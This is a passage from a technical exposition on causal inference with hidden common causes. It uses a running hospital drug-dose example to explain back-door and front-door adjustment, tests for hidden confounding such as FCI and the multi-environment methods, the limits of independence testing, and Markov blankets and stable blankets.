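At each clearance rate u, the level has mean 6 − 2u and variance 1. Averaging over u gives a mean of 6 and a variance of 5, which yield the correct risk of about 19% without anyone setting a dose.

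The same three factors can answer other questions. If something sets clearance to 1, we delete the factor P(u). Doctors then give an average dose of 1, and the average level stays at 2 − 2 = 0. But the method needs data on the relevant combinations of dose and clearance. If doctors never gave dose 3 to patients who clear the drug slowly, the records would not contain P(y | 3, u) for them.

If the model omits clearance, the calculation starts from P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). Deleting P(x) and setting x = 3 leaves P(y | 3), which gives the old regression's risk of 0.2%. The deletion fails because it doesn't fully remove the doctors' rule, P(x | u), from the model. The remaining factor, P(y | x), still depends on the rule because it averages over clearance with the weights P(u | x) = P(x | u) P(u) / P(x).

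### When one effect is enough

Causal sufficiency is a strong assumption to make about a whole model. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* describes it as arbitrary in principle and warns that excluding hidden variables for simplicity can produce an unrealistic model. A modeller who needs to estimate only one effect can make a weaker assumption.

Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for whether adjusting for a set of variables Z removes the confounding of one effect, that of X on Y. No member of Z may be a descendant of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. If both conditions hold, then

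P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

With clearance as Z, this is the calculation that gave 19%.

Suppose age affects both clearance and susceptibility to side effects, but nobody recorded age. A model of clearance, dose, level and side effects then fails causal sufficiency. Adjusting for clearance still gives the right effect of the dose on both the level and side effects, because every path into the dose from either of them runs through clearance, where the adjustment blocks it. But the effect of clearance on side effects is confounded, because the path through age stays open. A doctor can therefore use the model to choose a dose, but not to find out whether speeding up clearance would prevent side effects.

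More generally, measuring all the direct causes of a treatment is enough to estimate its effects, so a modeller can sometimes justify omitting a variable by finding out how people chose the treatment. *Hidden Variables* discusses two treatments for kidney stones, where the one that appears worse in the records is better once the analyst accounts for stone size. If the doctors knew nothing about the patients except stone size, no other confounder is possible. If the analyst doesn't know what the doctors knew, another hidden variable might reverse the conclusion again, and in principle the reversals could continue indefinitely.

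An effect can be identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observed distribution determine it, even when no set of measured variables passes the back-door test. Pearl's example is smoking and lung cancer, with a hidden genotype that might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the genotype doesn't affect tar directly, then measurements of tar make up for the missing genotype. In general, a set Z satisfies the front-door criterion if

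- every directed path from X to Y passes through Z,
- no open back-door path connects X and Z, and
- X blocks every back-door path between Z and Y.

The effect of X is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The inner sum is the effect of Z on Y, adjusted for X. The outer sum weights it by the effect of X on Z.

The same method can recover the effect in the dose example. Let X be the prescribed dose and M the amount the patient actually swallows, and suppose M = X + f and Y = 2M − 2U + e′, where f is independent noise with variance 1. Clearance, U, is again missing from the records. Regressing M on X gives an unconfounded slope of 1. Regressing Y on M and X together gives a slope of 2 on M, because including X blocks the path M ← X ← U → Y. The effect of the prescription is correctly estimated as 1 × 2 = 2, whereas regressing Y on X alone still gives 1. If the prescribed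 dose is set to 3, the front-door formula correctly gives about a 25% chance that the level exceeds 8, but among patients whose doctors chose that dose the chance is only 3%. The method requires that clearance not affect how much patients swallow and that the prescription affect the level only through the amount swallowed.

Pearl also reports a more general condition from Tian and Pearl. After removing variables that do not affect Y, the effect of X on Y is identifiable if every path between X and any of its children includes an arrow that leaves a measured variable. The original dose example fails this condition because both arrows in X ← U → Y leave clearance, which is unmeasured. The model with M meets it because the dose's only child is M, and the path X ← U → Y ← M includes an arrow that leaves M.

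### Constant causes and selected records

Almost any variable could in principle be a common cause of almost any others. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines imagine a dictator who makes the number of births in Chicago depend on the price of tea in China. Their definition remains usable because it exempts causes that have the same value throughout the population. If all patients on the ward eat the same diet, diet can't make dose and level correlated, even if it affects both.

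Sufficiency therefore depends on the population, and pooling records can destroy it. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines cite a 1903 example from the statistician Udny Yule. Half of fathers and half of sons have some trait, as do a tenth of mothers and a tenth of daughters, and the trait is not inherited in either line. If the two records are mixed in equal parts, the trait looks hereditary, because 43% of the offspring of parents with the trait have it, compared with 30% of all offspring. Sex is constant within each record but varies in the mixture. A cause that is constant in one population can also take a different value in another. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, raise a related worry about applying one hospital's trial results at another hospital, where the hidden confounders may be different.

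Selection can bias an estimate even when no common cause is missing. Suppose a hospital ward assigns high and low doses of a drug by lottery, and half of its patients clear the drug slowly. The high dose poisons only the slow clearers, and the ward moves poisoned patients to intensive care, which keeps separate records. The dose and poisoning have no common cause, because a lottery determined the dose. But the ward's records contain no poisonings, and the high dose poisoned half of those who received it.

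*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) shows how to represent hidden selection with the two-headed arrow normally used for a hidden common cause. The similarity makes hidden selection and hidden common causes hard to tell apart. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) gives a pattern of independences that implies two variables have a hidden common cause if there is no selection. Selection can produce the same pattern without a hidden common cause. In both cases, the pattern implies that neither variable causes the other.

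### Changed conditions and side effects of the intervention

Suppose the noise term e′ in the equation for the blood level is entirely the effect of grapefruit juice, which can raise the levels of some drugs. Juice affects the level but not the dose, so a model with clearance, dose and level can omit it and still be causally sufficient. Then the hospital kitchen starts serving more juice, and the mean of e′ rises from 0 to 2. At a set dose of 3, the average level is now 8 and half of the patients exceed the toxic limit. The truncated factorisation still gives 19%, because P(y | x, u) is an average over the amounts of juice that patients used to drink.

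Beckers notes that sufficiency places no condition on causes of a single variable and defines a stronger condition, causal completeness, under which the model's background variables screen off its other variables from all their remaining causes. It is easy to make a model complete on paper by adding one variable that stands for everything missing. That would not help the hospital, which could not know that this variable's distribution had changed. In practice, Beckers expects to establish completeness mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs (including AI systems) and some manufacturing processes.

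An intervention can also change an omitted variable. Suppose nurses give the set doses by injection instead of as tablets, and that this raises e′ by half a unit for every unit of dose. The average level at dose 3 is then 7.5 instead of 6, and the chance of exceeding 8 is about 41%. The model of clearance, dose and level omitted no common cause, but do(3) describes an action that changes only the dose, and the injections also changed e′. Soares and colleagues represent the difference between observing and setting X by an extra variable, much like Pearl's switch. They require Y to be independent of this variable given X and any variables in the adjustment. Injections violate the requirement because the switch then affects the blood level through e′ as well as through the dose. Economists have a separate condition, super exogeneity, for relationships that must hold when policy changes.

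Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines stress that nothing guarantees that a policy will change only the variable it targets. Much of experimental design, including blinding, exists to ensure that a treatment changes only its target. In one of their examples, a research institute funded by car insurers regressed fatality rates on car length, car weight and other variables, and found that people in smaller cars died more often. Others used this result to argue that federal policies to make American cars smaller would increase deaths. But the danger of driving a small car depends partly on the size of the other cars on the road, and the policy would have made those smaller too.

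## Whether data can reveal an omitted common cause

In the records of the dose example, the dose X has variance 2, the blood level Y has variance 5, and their covariance is 2. Both are normally distributed with mean 0, so these three numbers contain everything that any quantity of records could show about the pair. The two hospitals compared earlier both produce them, and so does a third:

| Hospital | How doses and levels arise | Effect of one more unit of dose |
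|---|---|---|
| Compensating doctors | X = U + e, Y = 2X − 2U + e′ | 2 |
| No hidden cause | X = noise of variance 2, Y = X + noise of variance 3 | 1 |
| Faulty test | X = U + e, Y = 2U + e′ | 0 |

In the original hospital, where doctors compensate, U is the clearance rate. In the hospital with the faulty test, U is the severity of the illness. Doctors there give sicker patients higher doses, and the laboratory's test responds to a substance that sicker patients produce, so the dose has no effect on the reading. For any effect of the dose, positive or negative, some set of coefficients gives the same three numbers, so the records do not determine even the sign of the effect.

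No test that uses only dose and level can distinguish these hospitals. To detect a hidden cause, an analyst needs more variables, records from several places, or a natural or planned experiment, and each of these also requires some assumptions.

### Patterns that point to a hidden cause

Suppose the hospital with the faulty test also records the doctor's prescribing habits D, which are the only source of e, and the test kit used, B, which is the only source of e′:

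X = U + D

Y = 2U + B

Habits (D) affect the dose (X), and the kit (B) affects the reading (Y). D is independent of Y, and B is independent of X, yet X and Y have a correlation of 0.63. Under faithfulness, no acyclic graph over these four variables alone can produce this pattern. No arrow can join either independent pair. An arrow between D and B would create the chain D → B → Y or B → D → X, which would make one of those pairs dependent. Only an arrow between X and Y could then explain their correlation, but X → Y would make D dependent on Y, and Y → X would make B dependent on X. A hidden common cause of X and Y can produce the pattern, because X is then a collider that blocks the path from D to Y, and Y is a collider that blocks the path from B to X.

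The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference), which Spirtes and colleagues introduced in 1995, searches for such patterns. As Averin and colleagues describe it, FCI starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It removes the line between two variables if it finds a set of other variables given which they are independent, and it stores that set. Because there may be hidden causes, it has to try more sets than an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency. It then examines every triple in which a middle variable is joined to two outer variables that are not joined to each other. If the middle variable is not in the set that separated the outer two, it must be a collider, so FCI puts arrowheads pointing to it on both lines. Further rules extend these marks to other lines.

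In the example, D and Y are unconditionally independent, so X is a collider between them. Y is likewise a collider between X and B. The line between dose and reading therefore gets an arrowhead at both ends (X ↔ Y), which means that neither causes the other. Unless selection explains their association, they have a hidden common cause.

FCI puts a circle at the end of a line when the independences don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail. The line from D to X has a circle at D because habits (D) might cause the dose (X) or share a hidden cause with it. If the records contain only dose and level, the line between them has circles at both ends, and the records could have come from any of the three hospitals. An arrow X → Y in the output means that X is a cause of Y, but in most cases X and Y could also have a hidden common cause.

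Recording the same two variables in the hospital with compensating doctors gives a worse result. Clearance cancels out of the level there, leaving Y = 2D + B, so dose and level are independent given the doctor's habits. FCI therefore removes the line between them. Its output fits the records perfectly but falsely implies that the dose has no effect on the level, that the two have no hidden common cause, and that habits are connected to the level by some route that bypasses the dose.

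An analyst who knows that the doctor's habits affect the level only through the dose, and share no hidden cause with the level, would draw the opposite conclusion from the same records. Because habits still predict the level among patients on the same dose, this analyst would infer that dose and level have a hidden common cause, which conditioning on the dose has connected to the habits. The analyst can also recover the correct effect as Cov(D, Y) / Cov(D, X) = 2. A variable used in this way is called an instrument. Both conclusions fit the records equally well.

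### Constraints beyond independence

An instrument is itself an assumption, but data can sometimes contradict it. Suppose a hospital sends a letter recommending a drug to a random half of its patients. For an instrument Z and a treatment and outcome with finitely many values, Pearl showed in 1995 that

max over x of Σ_y max over z of P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

If 80% of patients who get the letter take the drug and recover, and 80% of those who don't get it take the drug and fail to recover, the sum for patients who take the drug is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, above the limit of 1. At least 60% of patients would then take the drug with or without the letter but recover only if they got the letter, so the letter must affect recovery by a route other than the drug. The inequality allows for any hidden cause of treatment and outcome, so data that satisfy it don't show whether one exists.

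Verma constraints, named after Thomas Verma, can provide evidence of a hidden cause where ordinary independences cannot. Suppose Monday's dose a affects Tuesday's level b, doctors choose Wednesday's dose c by looking only at b, and c affects Friday's outcome d. Neither a nor b affects d in any other way, but a hidden trait affects both b and d. No set of the recorded variables makes a and d independent. Even so, the sum

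Σ_b P(b | a) P(d | a, b, c)

is the same for every a, because it is the distribution of d when someone sets Wednesday's dose, and Monday's dose then has no influence on d. A graph that replaced the hidden trait with direct arrows from a and b to d would imply the same independences, but would satisfy this constraint only by coincidence.

### Comparing many hospitals

Suppose many hospitals have compensating doctors, and each hospital has its own general level of prescribing H, which varies between hospitals with variance 1:

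X = H + U + e

Y = 2X − 2U + e′

Within one hospital, the expected clearance of a patient on dose X is (X − H)/2, so the expected level is 2X − (X − H) = X + H. Each hospital's records alone would give the usual misleading slope of 1, but the line is higher in hospitals that prescribe more, because a high dose there is weaker evidence of fast clearance.

A simple test is therefore whether the relationship between dose and level is the same in every hospital, much as econometricians check whether a relationship survives a change of policy. But hospitals also differ in diet, nursing and equipment, which can change this relationship even without a hidden common cause. Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, allow for such differences and assume instead that the mechanisms vary independently, so that how a hospital prescribes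 carries no information about how its patients respond. They also assume faithfulness, the same causal graph in every hospital, and that the outcome does not affect the treatment.

Under these assumptions, they prove that a hidden common cause exists exactly when one patient's treatment helps predict the outcome of another patient in the same hospital, given the second patient's own treatment and both patients' recorded confounders. In the example, a patient on dose 3 has an expected level of 4.5 if another patient there also gets dose 3, but an expected level of 3 if the other patient gets dose −3, because the other patient's dose is a clue to H. Without a hidden cause, the other patient's dose would not help predict the level, even if diets differed between hospitals.

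In simulations, Karlsson and Krijthe detected hidden causes more often when the causes were stronger and when there were more environments (hospitals, in this example). They also ran the test on data that combined covariates from American twin births with simulated treatments and outcomes, using states as the environments. The test detected one remaining hidden confounder less often after adjustment for four others than after adjustment for two, probably because conditional independence tests lose power as they condition on more variables.

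Karlsson and Krijthe's later method, from *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025), avoids conditional independence tests. It fits one regression for the treatment and one for the outcome in each environment, then tests whether the two sets of coefficients vary together. In the dose example, a hospital's average dose and the intercept of its regression line for the level both equal H, so they are perfectly correlated across hospitals. To decide how much correlation is suspicious, the method repeatedly shuffles one set of coefficients between environments, using resampled data to allow for errors in the fitted coefficients.

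The following rates come from simulations with 100 environments of 100 records each. The true relationships were cubic, and the outcome mechanism differed between environments. The tests had a target false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The kernel tests assume no particular curve shape.

| Test | False alarms without a hidden cause | Detections with a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, fitting cubic curves | 4% | 100% |
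| Coefficients, fitting straight lines | 65% | 53% |
| Another patient's treatment, kernel test | 11% | 35% |
| Same relationship everywhere, kernel test | 38% | 34% |

The new method was excellent with cubic curves, but with straight lines it indicated a hidden common cause more often when there was none. The kernel version of the 2022 test in the table also includes corrections. In a separate simulation, the false alarm rate was 28% for the original version and 4% for the corrected one.

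An alarm can mean a hidden cause, a badly chosen model or mechanisms that do not vary independently. For example, the mechanisms would not vary independently if hospitals that see many toxic reactions lowered their usual dose. Prescribing would then be related to how patients react, even if no hidden variable affected both the dose and the level of individual patients.

Karlsson and Krijthe argue in their 2022 paper that a negative result "can only be interpreted as having no hidden confounders present", because dependent mechanisms can cause only false positives. That claim is too strong for finite data, since the same kind of test missed 65% of hidden causes in the table. Both methods also depend on certain differences between hospitals. If every hospital prescribes by the same rule and has the same mix of patients, comparing them can't reveal the hidden cause, however many hospitals take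 part.

### What a single accident can show

Suppose a nurse misreads a chart and gives a patient a dose of 6. In the hospital with no hidden cause, the blood level will be around 6. In the hospital with compensating doctors, it will be around 12, because the mistake was unrelated to the patient's clearance. The regression from the old records predicts 6 in both hospitals, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. A level of 12 is 3.5 standard deviations above that prediction, and a deviation that large has a probability of about 1 in 2,000. A single accidental dose can therefore distinguish the two hospitals, even though unlimited routine records cannot.

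*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) develops this kind of reasoning into a test of a whole causal graph. The test relies on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Each variable gets a score, −log p, where p is the probability of a value at least as extreme given the values of its supposed causes. If the graph is correct, the scores of all variables except the one where the fault began are independent and follow a standard exponential distribution, so a single event is enough to calculate a valid p-value. For example, suppose a fault begins at one variable in a graph of 20, and the smallest p among the other 19 is 0.0001. The p-value for the whole graph is then 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁹, or about 0.002.

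An analyst who doesn't know where the fault began needs to know only the maximum number of places where it could have begun. The test then leaves out every possible set of that size in turn and reports the largest p-value. Guessing the source from the same event and then testing the rest would invalidate the result.

Orchard and colleagues applied their tests to measurements from a cloud-computing application. Engineers often reverse the arrows in the map of which service calls which and use the result as such an application's causal graph. Under heavy traffic, the tests rejected this graph for almost every anomaly. For a laboratory light experiment whose causal structure was well understood, the tests rejected the graph no more often than chance would explain.

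The tests are guaranteed to have power only against certain errors, such as listing no causes for an affected variable or listing its effects as its causes. Omitting a common cause is not one of these errors, though the overdose shows that it can produce an alarm. An alarm also does not identify the error. The overdose is more than four standard deviations above the average dose, so the regression has practically no data there, and a response that curves upwards at high doses could explain the level of 12 as well as a hidden common cause could.

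### Why a pass is weaker than a failure

Data can refute causal sufficiency only under some further assumption, because a graph with no hidden causes and an arrow between every pair of variables can fit any distribution. If the analyst assumes faithfulness, independent mechanisms or the absence of certain arrows, data can contradict sufficiency, but confirming it is harder.

Observational data alone cannot establish causal sufficiency, because for any model with no hidden causes and at least one arrow, a second model with a hidden common cause produces exactly the same data. Some variable X in the first model has no parents but affects others. The second model adds a hidden variable U with the distribution that X had, makes X a copy of U, and moves the arrows that left X so that they leave U instead. U is then a common cause of X and every variable that X affected in the first model, and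 setting X changes no other variable.

Faithfulness rules out exact copies, and if it holds, some patterns of dependence and independence exclude a hidden common cause of a particular pair of variables. Suppose two independent variables affect X, both are correlated with Y, and both become independent of Y once X is known. If X and Y had a hidden common cause, X would be a collider between that cause and the other two variables, so knowing X would make them dependent on Y. The pattern therefore implies that X affects Y without confounding. Passing a test can show no more than this, and the conclusion depends entirely on faithfulness and on correct judgements of independence.

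Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests*, propose stating the problem in the result of the test. An ordinary test either rejects a hypothesis or doesn't, and people often take a failure to reject as support. A ternary test has a third outcome for data that would fit either answer. For example, suppose a hospital treats half of its patients and 80% of those recover. The recovery rate if everyone were treated must then lie between

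P(treated and recovered) = 0.4

and

P(treated and recovered) + P(not treated) = 0.9

because nobody knows how the untreated half would have responded. The data can show that the rate is above 0.3 or below 0.95. Whether it is above 0.6 is undetermined, and more patients of the same kind would not change that. By the copying argument, a ternary test of causal sufficiency that did not assume faithfulness would never return a confirmation.

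Bhadane and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, such a test can keep its errors low for all the distributions in a category only if the category is closed, which means that its members cannot come arbitrarily close to a distribution outside it. Dependence is not closed, because a dependence can be arbitrarily weak. This problem affects every method that infers causes from independences.

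### Limits of testing for independence

Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no generally valid test of conditional independence has useful power when the variables are continuous. If a test gives at most 5% false alarms for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its chance of detecting any particular dependence is also at most 5%. This is because for any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z, there is an almost identical one in which the distant decimal places of Z encode the value of X. In the second distribution, X and Y are independent given the exact value of Z, but a finite sample isn't enough to distinguish it from the first.

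Every useful test therefore restricts the possible distributions, for example by assuming smooth or linear relationships. Fisher's Z test, which Averin and colleagues describe as the usual default for continuous data, in effect assumes that the variables are jointly normal. If they are not, either zero partial correlation or conditional independence can hold without the other, and more data will not fix the error. Categorical data avoid the problem of distant digits, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the patients into 1,024 groups, many of which will be nearly empty.

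James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman found a different limit in 2003, which remains even if each test of independence is well behaved. Methods such as FCI are pointwise consistent under faithfulness, so for any one faithful system the chance of error goes to zero as the data grow. The four proved that when hidden common causes are possible, no test for a causal effect is uniformly consistent. This means that no sample size guarantees a low chance of error for all faithful systems at once, even if the analyst knows the variables' time order.

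The compensating doctors show why. Suppose they raise the dose by k units for each unit of clearance, so that X = kU + D. The effect of the dose on the level is 2 whatever k is. If k is exactly 1, dose and level are independent given the doctor's habits, and FCI wrongly removes the line between them. If k is slightly different, the system is faithful, but the partial correlation that shows FCI's mistake is tiny:

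| Compensation k | Partial correlation of dose and level, given habits | Patients needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.20 | about 200 |
| 0.99 | −0.02 | about 20,000 |
| 0.999 | −0.002 | about 2 million |

These sample sizes are for Fisher's Z test at the 5% level. For any number of patients, a k close enough to 1 makes the correlation too small for the test to detect reliably. The resulting error in the estimated effect is still 2, however small the correlation is.

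Jiji Zhang and Spirtes studied a stronger assumption, strong faithfulness, which requires any partial correlation that isn't zero to exceed a fixed minimum. This restores uniform consistency for linear models with normal noise. A minimum of 0.1 would exclude doctors who compensate for between about 95% and 105% of clearance, which is what skilful doctors aim for.

Benchmarks give some idea of how much violated assumptions matter in practice. Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), in *TCD-Arena*, ran ten methods for learning causal graphs from time series about 30 million times, on simulated data with 33 kinds of violation at five levels of severity. They simulated hidden confounding in two ways. In one, outside variables affected several recorded variables at the same moment. In the other, they deleted a variable that influenced others with a delay and could be influenced by them.

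Stein and colleagues scored each method by the number of errors in its graph relative to the size of the true graph, so lower is better. For delayed effects, averaged over all the violations, the best single method was VarLiNGAM, which assumes that there are no hidden confounders. It scored 0.41. SVAR-RFCI, a relative of FCI that allows for hidden confounders, scored 0.52, and using correlations alone scored 0.58. These averages do not isolate hidden confounding, and the score gives little credit to a method that leaves an arrow undecided when the data cannot settle it. Still, the results suggest that dropping the assumption of causal sufficiency doesn't make a method more robust overall. Stein and colleagues got a better score, 0.36, with a linear combination of the methods' outputs, though they trained it on simulated data with the same kinds of violation.

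### What randomising the dose settles

Assigning doses by lottery breaks their link with clearance and every other patient trait, recorded or not, so it gives the correct slope of 2 instead of 1. If the lottery doses vary as much as the doctors' doses did, about 20 patients give an 80% chance of showing that the slope is not 1. The analyst then knows that something confounded the records, even without measuring clearance or knowing about it. The lottery patients must come from the same population as the patients in the records, because otherwise a real difference in how they respond could look like confounding.

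The slopes can be equal even when a cause has been omitted. The biases from two omitted causes can cancel, and an omitted cause can change the spread of outcomes without changing the slope, as in the earlier example where X was the square of U. Comparing whole distributions is therefore a better check than comparing slopes.

Assigning doses by lottery reveals only the effect of the dose. The blood level and a side effect could still have a hidden common cause, so the lottery cannot establish causal sufficiency for a model that contains the dose, the blood level and the side effect. The lottery must also change only the dose, unlike the injections that altered the blood level by a second route. Karlsson (2026), in *Safer causal inference*, adds that even experiments normally rely on the assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person. This assumption can fail in vaccine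 trials, because vaccinated people may protect those around them.

Some treatments, perhaps including an AI system's outputs, are easy to randomise, but many are not. In the 1950s no one could ethically assign people to smoke, and cancers would have taken too long to appear. As Karlsson recounts, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 by calculating how strong such a factor would have to be. If smokers get lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers and a gene accounts for all of the difference, the gene must be at least ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Most experts found a factor that strong implausible and accepted that smoking causes cancer, although no test had ruled the gene out.

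## Markov blankets and what they screen off

Hidden common causes matter most to someone predicting the effects of an intervention. Predicting a variable while conditions stay the same is easier, because the modeller only needs a set of variables that makes all the others useless for the prediction. Judea Pearl named such a set a Markov blanket in 1988. A set M is a Markov blanket of a target T if T is independent of all the remaining variables given M.

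The set of all variables except T is always a blanket, so only small blankets are useful. A Markov boundary is a blanket with no proper subset that is also a blanket. Confusingly, many authors call the boundary "the Markov blanket".

### The boundary in a graph

In an acyclic graph, the parents of T, its children and its children's other parents together form a Markov blanket of T. This follows from d-separation, the rule for reading independences off a graph, because conditioning on these variables blocks every path from T to a variable outside the set.

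- If the path starts T ← P, the parent P is known, and it blocks the path because an arrow leaves it.
- If the path starts T → C → …, the child C blocks it for the same reason.
- If the path starts T → C ← Q, the child C is a collider, so knowing it opens the path. But Q is another parent of C, which puts it in the set, and Q blocks the path because an arrow leaves it.

Under faithfulness, this blanket is also the boundary. Nothing can block a direct arrow, so the parents and children must stay in. Once a child is known, its other parents carry information about T, so they must stay in too.

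The graph of the hospital ward was

K → U, U → X, D → X, X → Y, U → Y, Y → S, S → R

where K is kidney function, U clearance, D the doctor's prescribing habits, X the dose, Y the blood level, S side effects and R a report to the pharmacy. Suppose the target is the clearance rate U. Its parent is K, its children are X and Y, and the other parent of X is D. The boundary is therefore {K, X, Y, D}, and the side effects and the report can go. The doctor's habits have no connection with the patient's clearance except through the dose, but they help to interpret the dose.

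For the blood level Y, the boundary is {X, U, S}.

### When there is more than one boundary

The simplest way to get two Markov boundaries is to record the same quantity twice. If a chart gives a patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and temperature helps predict the target, each boundary contains exactly one of the two readings.

The dose example contains a less obvious pair. Suppose again that the doctor's habits are the only source of the term e, so that

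X = U + D

Y = 2X − 2U + e′ = 2D + e′

Leaving symptoms aside, an analyst can predict the blood level from dose and clearance together or from the doctor's habits alone. Both predictions leave a variance of 1. The two sets have no variable in common, and dropping any variable from either set would make its prediction worse. The analyst can read only the first set from the graph, because the second depends on an exact cancellation. A model built on the second set would predict blood levels as well as possible without including the dose, even though each extra unit of dose raises the level by 2.

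The intersection property guarantees that T has only one Markov boundary. It states that if T is independent of A given B and C, and independent of B given A and C, then T is independent of A and B together given C. Suppose T had two different boundaries. Let C be the variables they share, A those only in the first, and B those only in the second. Given either boundary, T is independent of the other's extra variables, so by the intersection property C alone is a blanket. But a boundary is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it, so neither original set was a boundary.

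The property holds whenever every combination of values is possible. It fails here because X = U + D makes most combinations of dose, clearance and habits impossible. A nearly exact relation causes much the same trouble in practice. If habits explain all but 1% of the variance of e, the boundary is unique again. But the doctor's habits alone leave a variance of 1.04 instead of 1, a difference that a small study would not detect.

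In *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) study this problem for molecular signatures, which are sets of biological measurements, such as gene activity, that predict a disease or another trait. They prove that a signature is as predictive as possible and has no redundant variables if and only if it is a Markov boundary. Two laboratories could therefore publish gene lists that do not overlap but are both optimal for prediction.

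### Searching for a boundary in data

An analyst without a graph can look for a boundary using tests of conditional independence. *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection* (2022) describes one such method, grow-shrink. The growing phase goes through the candidates in some order, for example from the strongest association with the target to the weakest, and adds the first one that still depends on the target given the variables already chosen. It repeats this until no candidate qualifies. The shrinking phase then removes any variable that is independent of the target given the rest of the set.

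To see it at work, let the side effects in the dose example be a symptom score

S = Y + f

where f is independent normal noise with variance 1. The target is the level Y, and the candidates are the symptom S, the dose X, clearance U and kidney function K. The symptom has the strongest correlation with the level (0.91) and enters first. The dose (0.63) enters next. Clearance and kidney function both have zero correlation with the level, because the doctors compensate, so their order is arbitrary. Suppose kidney function comes first. It enters, because once the dose is known it carries information about clearance. Then clearance enters too. In the shrinking phase, kidney function is no longer any use and goes out again, which leaves the correct boundary, {S, X, U}.

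The algorithm found clearance, which an analyst who checked each variable separately would have discarded. But the growing phase tests only one candidate at a time. In the earlier game where a player wins if two coins match, neither coin alone is informative about the prize, so grow-shrink returns an empty set. To exclude such cases, the analyst has to assume that if the target is independent of each of several variables given the chosen set, it is independent of all of them together. This is true of jointly normal variables and of faithful distributions. The independence tests must also give correct results, and no test is reliable for every distribution.

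When there are several Markov boundaries, the algorithm finds only one, and the order of the candidates affects which one. If the doctor's habits (D) are in the records and are the only source of e, they have a correlation of 0.89 with the level, and the algorithm adds them right after the symptom (S). No other variable then qualifies, so the algorithm returns {S, D} and omits the dose.

Researchers also use blankets as a first step towards learning a whole causal graph, because blankets narrow down which variables could be neighbours. *Finding Latent Causes in Causal Networks* (2008) presents a method of this kind that allows for hidden common causes. In experiments, the method was about as accurate as the FCI algorithm and several orders of magnitude faster on large problems.

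### Predicting from a symptom, and setting it

*Computational causal discovery for post-traumatic stress in police officers* (2020) describes the Markov boundary as the smallest set of variables that gives the best possible prediction, under broad assumptions about the prediction method and the measure of error. A modeller can therefore drop every variable outside the boundary, but only if the data include every variable in it. If nobody measured clearance, the boundary of the blood level among the ward's remaining variables is {X, S, K, D}, because kidney function and the doctor's habits give information about clearance.

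Conditions must also stay the same, and the symptom shows why. For passive prediction it is very useful. Adding clearance to the dose cuts the variance around the prediction from 3 to 1, but adding the symptom instead cuts it to 0.75. With the whole boundary the variance is 0.5, and the best prediction is

x − u + s/2

This formula averages two estimates of the level, each with variance 1. The dose and clearance give 2x − 2u, and the symptom gives s.

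Setting the symptom, as the second drug did in the do-calculus example, gives no information about the level. If that drug sets S to 0 in patients with average clearance who got a dose of 3, their average level is still 6, but the formula predicts 3.

The formula also understates the effect of the dose. Its coefficient on x is 1, although the true effect is 2 and the model includes the confounder, clearance. The symptom term accounts for the rest. The prediction will be correct if a doctor raises the dose, waits and then enters the new symptom score. But a doctor who is still deciding whether to raise the dose, and enters the current symptom score, will predict only half of the rise.

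### Direct causes and stable blankets

One way to avoid these errors is to predict only from the direct causes of the target, here the dose and clearance. This reduces accuracy, often more than necessary, because some effects of the target may remain reliable predictors when conditions change. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams et al., 2019) defines a set of predictors, between the direct causes and the Markov boundary, that keeps the reliable effects.

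Suppose the records also include the drug's concentration in saliva, L, which equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The analyst fits a model to data from hospitals that all treat symptoms the same way, then uses it in a new hospital where routine anti-nausea treatment lowers every symptom score by 4.

| Predictors | Mean squared error in the original hospitals | Mean squared error in the new hospital |
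|---|---|---|
| Direct causes (X, U) | 1 | 1 |
| Stable blanket (X, U, L) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Markov boundary (X, U, L, S) | 0.33 | 2.1 |

The full Markov boundary predicts best in the setting where the analyst fitted the model and worst in other settings. Saliva and the symptom are both effects of the blood level, but the treatment doesn't alter saliva, so omitting it would double the error with no benefit.

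To find the stable blanket in a graph, the modeller first specifies what might change by adding intervention variables with arrows into whatever they affect. The modeller then discards every child of the target that has an arrow from an intervention variable, along with all of that child's descendants. (This removes reports of side effects as well as the side effects themselves, because the treatment alters both.) The stable blanket is the Markov boundary of the target among the remaining variables. It consists of the target's parents, its remaining children and those children's other parents.

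Pfister and colleagues prove that the average outcome predicted from this set stays correct under all the interventions considered, and that no other set with this property gives a lower mean squared error. If there are no interventions, the stable blanket is the whole Markov boundary. If interventions can affect every variable except the target, it contains only the target's direct causes.

The proof assumes that no intervention acts on the target's own equation. A change in how much grapefruit juice patients drink would violate this assumption and bias even predictions from the direct causes. Predictions are therefore stable only under a specified list of possible changes.

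Without a graph, an analyst can look for sets of predictors whose relationship with the target is the same in every available environment. Pfister and colleagues fit a regression on each of many sets, keep the regressions that are stable and accurate, and average their predictions. This works only if the available environments already include the changes that matter. Data from the table's original hospitals would not reveal that the symptom is unreliable.

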